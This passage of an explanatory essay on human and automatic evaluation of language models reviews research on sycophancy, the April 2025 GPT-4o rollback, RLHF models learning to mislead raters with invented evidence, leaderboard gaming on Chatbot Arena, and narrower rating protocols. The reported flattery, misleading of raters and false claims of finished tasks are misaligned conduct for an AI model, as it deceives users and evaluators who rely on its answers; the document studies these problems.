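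The simulations probably favour the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the scores from a model of the same kind. They also simulated only pairs of systems that differed, so the results don't show how often each analysis finds a difference that isn't there. Researchers have argued for decades about when it is acceptable to treat ordinal scores as ordinary numbers. Almost any analysis will find the difference if one system is far better than the other.

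Neither model can make up for having too few raters. With only three, the estimate of how much raters differ is mostly guesswork. Better instructions can help. One of the collections Howcroft and Rieser used repeated an earlier study with more detailed instructions, and its raters agreed more closely. When raters vary less, the same number of them can detect a smaller difference.

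## What do raters reward, and how does training on their approval change the test?

When people choose the better of two answers, they can be swayed by a confident tone, greater length or agreement with their own opinion, as well as by correctness. If developers train a model on such votes, it learns to produce whatever wins them. The model then scores better in a second round of voting, whether or not its answers have become more accurate.

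Suppose the newspaper runs a chatbot that answers readers' questions, and raters reward its answers like this:

reward = 1.0 × correct + 0.8 × confident

Each property counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Raters give correctness more weight, so they choose a correct, hesitant answer over a wrong, confident one 55% of the time. The original chatbot is right on 60% of questions and sounds confident on 30%. The table compares it with two possible new versions.

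| New version | Correct | Confident | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, always confident | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| Every answer correct, same tone | 100% | 30% | 59% |

The version that only changed its tone gains 0.8 points of reward on 70% of the questions, while the version that never makes a mistake gains 1.0 on 40%. The first therefore wins more often. It is also much easier to build, because a model can sound confident about anything.

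### Confident wording hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured which faults affect people's overall ratings. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text had any of ten faults, such as repetition or a factual error.

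Six of the ten faults lowered the overall score. Refusing a request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect, probably because refusals are obvious and factual errors take work to find. Raters agreed very closely on which answers were refusals (a Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) and less closely on which contained factual errors (0.64).

Asking raters separately about factual errors is only a partial remedy, as a second experiment showed. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write more assertively or more cautiously, then had crowd workers rate 1,500 new texts and carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more errors in cautious texts than in texts with ordinary wording, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

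Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious texts got the lowest scores, but these scores were partly justified because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The result about missed errors is stronger because it leaves out refusals and compares the crowd's labels with a careful check. However, the researchers did that check themselves, and they too could tell which texts were assertive.

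The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model when their answers had similar quality scores, but the two models differed in many other ways. The comparison does suggest that an answer can get a high score without being as assertive.

### Longer answers and style control

Length can have a similar effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained a language model using a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The trained language model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

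The operators of the voting site Chatbot Arena have tried to separate style from content. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(*β*(A) − *β*(B) + *γz*)

Here *β* is a model's strength, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. For length,

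*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 40-word answer with a 20-word one gives a *z* of 0.33, while comparing 520 words with 500 gives only 0.02. The regression estimates *β* and *γ* together from all the votes. If *γ* is 1, and A's answers have 300 words while B's have 100, then *z* is 0.5 and A would win 62% of the votes through length alone. If A does win 62%, the method rates the two models as equally strong.

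Li and colleagues also counted headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult requests.

The adjustment can also remove a real advantage. If voters prefer a longer answer because it usefully explains each step, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. The newspaper could run one by having an editor pad half of its chatbot's answers without adding information, then comparing the votes. If the padded answers won more often, voters would be rewarding length itself.

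Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and positive or negative sentiment because newer models seemed more emotional. That version still doesn't adjust for unfounded confidence. A short, plain, invented answer could even gain from style control, which compensates for brevity but doesn't check facts.

### Agreeing with the user

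People also like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing collections of human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training a model on the reward models' scores sometimes made it less truthful.

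A more recent study suggests that preference training isn't the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the first general training to release. Models with only this first stage of training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

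The further training includes both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and training on preferences, so some of the habit may come from the examples. Earlier studies also found that models could shift towards a user's wrong suggestion before either kind of training.

It is also unclear how well such tests match what people mean by flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not studied how people perceive it. When a model changes its answer after a user objects, the change may be flattery or a reasonable response to evidence that the user knows better.

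### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

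OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer half a point less than a frank one, while the reward from users' votes gives it one point more. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total, the flattering answer finishes 0.2 points behind. If the main reward makes up 60%, the flattering answer finishes 0.1 points ahead, and training starts to favour it. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

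Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

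The user trial was a weak check because it counted the same kind of votes that the model had been trained to get. The experts' vague unease was more informative here, though one case doesn't show that experts are usually right. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

Users who vote on responses may be more likely than paid raters to reward flattery. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a personal reason to prefer praise, while a paid rater who reads the same conversation usually doesn't.

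### When raters approve more answers but no more are right

Mistakes that people miss even when they check are a bigger problem than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once people look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

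The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the student raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

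| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters approved: before / after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own few tests, which many of the faulty programs passed.

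Raters with more time might have caught more of these mistakes. The passages had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Tools alone may not be enough, since the students could run the programs and still approved almost half of the faulty ones. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or the tools, so they couldn't measure how much either would help.

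They also trained models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. This is good evidence for scoring correctness separately, but such scoring only works if someone can find out which answers are correct.

### A bug in the experiment, and what RLHF can improve

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later argued that faults in the experiment had caused much of the effect. The training program had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the text it needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to give correct answers but can still learn to sound convincing.

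Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy.

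In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately hidden the passages from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They added that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software.

The hidden passages resemble a real problem, since the newspaper's raters might also judge a summary without opening the article, but developers would normally try to give a model enough text to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues found faults in all three settings but repeated the training for only one. They also didn't ask people to judge the new answers, so some may still be misleading. The original study is good evidence that a model can learn to get wrong answers past human raters, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF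 has this effect.

The repeated experiment also shows that RLHF can make answers more accurate. Its reward model had learned from general human preferences, but training with it raised accuracy by 23 points when both models had the full passages. In early work on InstructGPT, labellers preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. That preference alone could reflect style, but separate tests also found that the InstructGPT models were more truthful and produced less toxic text.

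### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also improve a score by choosing which version of a model to publish. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators complained that Meta had not made it clear that one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators also promised to add the version that anyone could download.

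In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million votes on 243 models on Chatbot Arena. Developers could test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues point out that the best of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

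They tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the company behind the site is now called, replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of about 21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

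Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 versions gained about 100 points in their simulation, but in another they report that testing 20 gained about 50. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 means winning 51.6%.

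New votes remove a version's advantage if it came from a lucky score, but not if voters really prefer that version. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be noise too, but if voters prefer the second version for its style, they will keep preferring it. LMArena, the operator, said in a post introducing the company that it is a positive thing when testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is reasonable if the aim is to please users, but voters' preference for a version doesn't show that it is more accurate.

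Frequent testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, but the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

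Arena data seems to be useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned what this kind of test rewards. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and only 500 fixed requests, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

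Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model has a "preliminary" score until it gets enough new votes after its release. The site also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had disappeared from comparisons without notice. But all developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit on private versions and publish every score.

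The October 2026 report also describes a new ranking for specific faults: doing things nobody asked for, attributing statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. Whether a model did one of these things is closer to a question of fact than which answer is better, but raters still need a way to check. Someone who sees only a model's final message can't tell whether it finished the task.

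## Do narrower questions give more reliable answers?

People asked which answer they prefer may choose one because it is longer or sounds more confident. Researchers can reduce this problem with a targeted protocol, which replaces the request for a general opinion with narrow, defined questions, such as whether a summary mentions a particular fact. Raters usually agree more closely on such questions, but other raters might still give different answers later, and the answers, even taken together, might not measure what the researchers want to know.

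### Splitting a summary into single facts

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduces a protocol for judging salience, or whether a summary includes an article's important information and leaves out the rest. People disagree about what is important, so the researchers used an existing reference summary as the standard and measured how much of its content each system's summary contained.

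They began by splitting every reference into atomic content units, short statements that contain one fact each. For each sentence they wrote a unit for the main point, then further units for the other facts, repeating only as much context as a reader would need. Crowd workers then read a system's summary and marked each unit as present or absent. The score is

score = units present / total units

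In one example, the researchers split the reference summary of a football report into nine units:

1. Chelsea did not get a penalty.
2. David Ospina clashed with Oscar.
3. David Ospina clattered Oscar.
4. Ospina plays for Arsenal.
5. Ospina is a goalkeeper.
6. The clash happened inside the box.
7. Oscar is Brazilian.
8. Oscar went off at half-time.
9. Didier Drogba replaced Oscar.

A summary by BRIO, the specialised summariser that lost to GPT-3 in Goyal and colleagues' study, contained all of these except 6 and 9, so it scored 7/9 (about 0.78). GPT-3's summary contained three and scored 0.33. It also mentioned that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty, but this didn't raise its score because the reference doesn't include it. When raters scored both summaries from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the article's key points, GPT-3's received 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

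The count is rough. Units 2 and 3 describe the same collision, so a summary that mentions it can get credit twice. Liu and colleagues also weighted all units equally, so Oscar's nationality counts as much as the missing penalty. The older Pyramid method (2004), which inspired the protocol, gave more weight to facts that several people had included in their reference summaries.

A longer summary has room for more facts, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted score for summaries longer than the reference:

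adjusted score = score × e^((1 − *L*)/*α*)

*L* is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and a smaller *α* means a stronger penalty. With *α* = 2, the value used for CNN/DailyMail articles, a summary 40% longer than its reference loses 18% of its score. The penalty can almost erase a difference between systems. GSum included 44.5% of the units and GLOBAL 36.4%, but GSum's summaries were about 40% longer. After the adjustment, GSum led by only 34.9 to 34.1.

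The study covered about 22,000 summaries by 28 systems. Writing the units took around 150 hours, or two to five minutes per reference, but researchers can reuse the units for any new system. If the newspaper had references for its 100 articles, it would need at most about eight hours to write the units. At the study's rates of $0.15 to $0.55 per summary, 600 crowd judgments would cost between $90 and $330. The crowd workers agreed closely on the summaries' scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, compared with 0.49 among those who rated SummEval.

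### Four questions about the same summaries

Liu and colleagues then had workers from the same pool rate summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 in three other ways:

| Question | What workers saw besides the summary | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good does the summary seem? | Nothing | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Does it capture the article's key points? | The article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
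| Is its content similar to the reference? | The reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Which units does it contain? | The reference and its units | 0.76 | −0.30 |

(The correlations compare the average scores and lengths of 12 systems. In the last row, the alpha comes from the full study and the correlation uses the adjusted score.)

Agreement among workers was high only when the researchers gave them a reference and split it into yes-or-no decisions. When they had the reference without this split, their alpha was 0.27, lower than when they saw only the summary.

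Giving workers the article made little difference to how the systems ranked. The systems' average scores with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Among four workers who had each rated summaries of about 20 articles, personal taste was a better guide to a worker's scores than the opinions of others who had read the same article. A worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with the article.

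This doesn't prove that workers ignored the articles, because a detailed, well-written summary looks good by itself and often covers the key points too, and a longer one can cover more. But the newspaper couldn't tell from such scores how much of a system's lead came from the content of its summaries.

The choice of question also reversed the result for GPT-3:

| | Seems good | Captures key points | Similar to reference | Share of units |
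|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | | |

GPT-3 ranked first when workers gave a general opinion of its summaries and last when they compared them with the reference. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and on outputs that people rated highly. Liu and colleagues warn that models tuned on human feedback may overfit unconstrained ratings by learning to satisfy preferences that raters already hold and that are unrelated to the source text.

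The results fit this warning but don't prove it, because the study didn't include the same model without that training. BRIO and BART had also learned from reference summaries in this collection, which gave them an advantage when workers looked for shared content. Workers liked the references least, so GPT-3 may have written better summaries that included different facts.

Unit counts therefore reliably measure how much of the reference a summary contains, which is useful if the reference is good. If the newspaper's editors list the facts that every summary of an article must include, each missing unit is a fault. But an old summary from a standard collection may contain units that a better summary would leave out.

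Individual workers agreed much less on the two general questions than on counting units, but the general questions had more statistical power to tell systems apart. This may be because the systems differed more in length and style than in the facts they included.

The units also depend on who writes them. "Arsenal goalkeeper David Ospina clattered Oscar inside the box" could be one unit or several. Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of a single fact may be impossible, and *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that the resulting differences in unit size make such evaluations harder to reproduce. This matters less within one study, because all systems are scored against the same units. Even experienced readers may not notice which units work best. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), annotators judged units written by people and by a language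 model to be about equally good, but the human-written units worked clearly better for scoring individual short summaries.

### Checking long texts clause by clause

Raters can check faithfulness without a reference by comparing a text with its source. FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues, splits a long answer into single facts and calculates the share that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting also helps people judge long summaries.

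The researchers used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, typically a little over 200 words long. They split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three experienced freelancers judged whether the source supported each piece. A summary's score is the percentage of supported pieces. For comparison, three people also rated each summary as a whole. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

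| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this gain comes from averaging, which partly cancels out random errors. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each rater misjudges one in ten at random. The raters' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 6.7 points out of 100, whereas one step on a five-point scale is at least 20 points. Clause-by-clause scores can therefore be more precise even if raters are no more careful with clauses than with whole summaries.

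The comparison is imperfect because the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with different raters. Splitting the summaries reduced the uncertainty, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order, for the stories and for the biomedical articles with copying blocked.

Judging every clause is slow. In one test, raters typically needed about 41 seconds per clause, so a summary with 20 clauses would take around 14 minutes. Krishna and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the work. When raters judged only a random half of the clauses, the ranking of the summaries stayed similar, but the differences between raters grew by 30% to 40%. Highlighting relevant sentences in the source didn't help, as raters spotted errors with 93% accuracy without highlights and 92% with them. Almost all of those asked said they had to read the whole source anyway.

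The newspaper would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because its summaries have only three sentences. Krishna and colleagues note that a one-sentence summary has just two or three clauses, so judging each clause separately is hardly different from judging the whole summary.

A narrow question can also reward copying. On the biomedical articles, the LongT5 system scored higher for faithfulness than the human writers because it copied so much. About 87% of the word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the source, compared with 54% for the human summaries. A program that pasted an article's first three sentences would never contradict the article, but it might leave out the most important information. The score also gives every clause the same weight, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong year of publication.

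### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have used narrow questions on a large scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, in which professional translators highlighted each error, labeled its type, such as accuracy or fluency, and rated it as major or minor. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A translation with one wrong phrase (major), one awkward word (minor) and the wrong quotation marks (minor punctuation) scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, while a perfect translation scores 0.

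The order in which translations rank depends on the weights chosen for errors. A major error adds 5 points, so a translation with one major error scores worse than one with three minor errors, but the order would be reversed if a major error added only 2. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings and still separated the systems.

They applied this method to translations from the 2020 evaluation at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. The official results ranked translations by overall scores. One of the three human translations into German finished last of ten, and the only rated human translation from Chinese into English finished last of nine. MQM ranked all five human translations in the study above all the machine translations.

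The raters had changed as well as the questions. Crowd workers had produced the official Chinese–English scores, and a mix of researchers and translators had produced the German ones. Freitag and colleagues therefore had a separate group of professional translators give plain scores from 0 to 6. These scores also put every human translation first. For German, they agreed with MQM on 44 of 45 pairs, and for Chinese the only difference was one tie. Most of the change in the rankings seems to come from the raters' expertise rather than the narrower questions.

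Marking errors still has advantages. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that MQM raters, who mark individual errors, agreed better than people giving overall scores, with agreement of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. Developers can also use the marks to see what to fix. For German, major errors added 0.94 points to the best machine system's average error score, but only 0.22 to the best human translator's.

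MQM is expensive because it needs trained experts, who can cost twice as much as other translators. Longer texts also get worse scores because they have room for more errors. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler version in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters mark errors as major or minor without naming the type, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. They typically needed 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM.

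The raters' overall scores matched the original MQM ranking better than scores the researchers calculated from the marks alone. The narrow task of marking errors may have helped mainly by preparing raters for the general question, because they had to look for errors before forming an opinion. The newspaper could likewise have raters mark unsupported statements before scoring the whole summary.

WMT adopted the method for its main evaluation in 2024, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators used it there to mark the systems' outputs. Researchers still use MQM when they need to know the types of error. For example, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it to look for translation errors in the tests given to language models.

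### Criteria written by experts

An open-ended request to a chatbot usually has no reference answer, but an expert can write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. In HealthBench, a 2025 test by OpenAI, doctors wrote rubrics for medical conversations.

In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tested whether specific criteria help people agree on which of two answers is better. They used 20 requests and divided 15 experienced raters into three groups. One group only chose the better answer. Another rated both answers against a general description of quality before choosing. The third group first answered four to eight yes-or-no questions that four experienced annotators had written about each request.

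| Before choosing, raters... | Fleiss' kappa | Requests with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| had no guidance | 0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| used a general description of quality | 0.32 | 7 of 20 |
| answered questions about the request | 0.52 | 11 of 20 |

Raters who answered the specific questions chose the answer that passed more of them 89% of the time. The questions therefore seem to have guided their choices, which explains the agreement. But the four annotators had already decided what mattered when they wrote the questions, and the raters mostly applied that decision. If four other people had written different questions, raters might have agreed just as closely on the other answer. The study is also small, and Contextual AI, the company behind it, was presenting its own scoring method.

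A rubric can also miss the overall quality of a piece of work. As in Epoch AI's tests, work can meet most of the requirements and still be unacceptable. A single failed requirement can make a report useless. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that when a program did the scoring, eight general questions predicted human preferences better than questions written for each request.

GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025, keeps the general question but has people from the relevant profession answer it. They compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Hiding the source prevents raters from simply favouring human work, although those who often use language models may recognise a model's style. Experts can also weigh a fatal mistake against nine small successes, which is impossible with a simple count. But their verdicts still depend on what they value, so the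 newspaper would need enough experts to keep one person's taste from deciding the result.

### Can readers do more with the text?

A task-based evaluation measures whether people do better at a task when they use the text, rather than asking for their opinions of its quality. Such studies are rare. Of the 162 papers on long summaries that Krishna and colleagues reviewed, only one included a task-based evaluation.

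Freitag and colleagues describe two examples from earlier translation research. Scarton and Specia (2016) proposed testing readers' comprehension. Forcada and colleagues (2018) proposed removing words from a good human translation and asking readers to fill the gaps, with the machine translation as a hint. Readers can guess some of the words without a hint, so it is important to test a group that doesn't get one. If that group fills 30% of the gaps correctly, and readers fill 70% with system A's translation and 60% with system B's, then A has helped by 40 percentage points and B by 30.

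Answers to such questions are right or wrong, so raters' preferences for length or tone matter less. But the result applies to one task. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-3's summaries were among the best for labelling topics and among the worst for answering detailed questions, so the newspaper would have to choose a task that resembles what its readers do.

Comparing summaries this way would also require many readers. If 60% can answer a question after reading A's summary and 50% after reading B's, the newspaper needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person answers one question. Asking each person several questions would reduce this number, but less than proportionally, because some people are better at answering questions than others.

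Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested two kinds of automatic feedback by asking 16 AI researchers and engineers to use them to examine their own systems. Participants identified an average of 7.4 types of error with results from specific questions and 3.2 with an LLM judge's general verdicts. This suggests that narrow results are more helpful to developers, though a longer list of errors isn't necessarily more accurate.

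### What happens when someone repeats a narrow evaluation?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from translation. Kocmi and colleagues had ten experienced professionals repeat part of an MQM evaluation from WMT 2023. The original raters had marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, and the new raters marked 0.53. The average penalty fell from 7.1 points to 1.2, which corresponds to a CV* of about 142. Yet the new raters put 74 of 78 pairs of translations in the same order as the original raters had.

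The marks were much less stable. When the new raters repeated the work two months later, they marked at least part of the same text only 29% of the time, and chose the same severity and detailed error type as well 8% of the time. MQM may therefore be a good way to rank systems even if individual marks are unreliable. An editor who used the marks to correct a translation would get very different advice depending on who made them and when.

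The researchers also ran Error Span Annotation twice, with different people. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other marked 1.00, but their average overall scores were close, at 81.8 and 84.5 (a CV* of about 3). The method agreed with the original MQM evaluation on 74 of 78 pairs. All these repetitions used English–German translations, so other languages could give different results.

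Other narrow questions have given inconsistent results when laboratories repeated the studies. August and colleagues' raters only had to decide whether a scientific definition contained an error, but the systems ranked in a different order when the study was repeated. Belz and colleagues found better repeatability when a larger group of raters compared the quality of texts and had few possible answers. CV* was below 22 in all seven ReproNLP experiments of this kind. This suggests that a simple answer format helps most when enough people answer and the judgment is manageable. Whether a definition contains an error is a yes-or-no question, but a rater may need an hour of research to answer it.

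The gains in agreement described above for content units, clause-by-clause checking and expert questions were each measured within a single study. Krishna and colleagues found theirs in two collections, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but no second team repeated the ratings. In Liu and colleagues' main study, one person wrote the units for each reference, so the alpha of 0.76 measures how well workers agreed when given the same list. To find out whether its own ranking depends on the list of units, the newspaper would need another editor to write new units and another group of raters to mark them.

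## Can language models replace human raters or check them?

Narrow questions take people a long time to answer, so researchers increasingly ask a language model instead. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, say they were the first to propose this. They gave four models the instructions, texts and questions that human raters would get. The texts were 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, much like those that Karpinska and colleagues had shown to crowd workers. Three English teachers rated the same stories from 1 to 5.

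Each cell gives the average for human stories, then for GPT-2's.

| | Cohesiveness | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 / 2.48 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

The two strongest models rated the human-written stories higher on all four criteria, as the teachers did. The weaker text-curie-001 rated the human-written and machine-written stories almost the same. ChatGPT also gave violent or rude stories low scores for enjoyment, probably because of its safety training.

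On individual stories, the models and the teachers agreed much less. Chiang and Lee measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For GPT-2's stories, τ between text-davinci-003 and the teachers ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. Ignoring ties, this means they ordered 56% of pairs the same way for grammar and about 72% for relevance. But the teachers also disagreed with each other about these stories (Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.21 and 0.14), so we can't conclude from a low τ that the model was wrong.

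### Good judges of some things

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 collections of texts. GPT-4o did best overall, but its results varied widely. The last column shows how well a single human rater agreed with the raters' combined answer.

| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
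| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman's ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Machine-written recipes | Spearman's ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations (WMT 2020) | Spearman's ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The newspaper could reasonably have tried GPT-4o for checking facts in summaries, but not for judging safety. Part of the problem with safety was that models often refused to answer or explained instead of giving a verdict, and the researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones.

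Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded scales, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan found the reverse for SummEval, where a model's scores matched the experts' fairly well and the crowd's hardly at all. The experts and non-experts in Bavaresco and colleagues' study had mostly judged different texts, so the tasks may explain the difference. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because both groups rated the same summaries, but it covers only one collection.

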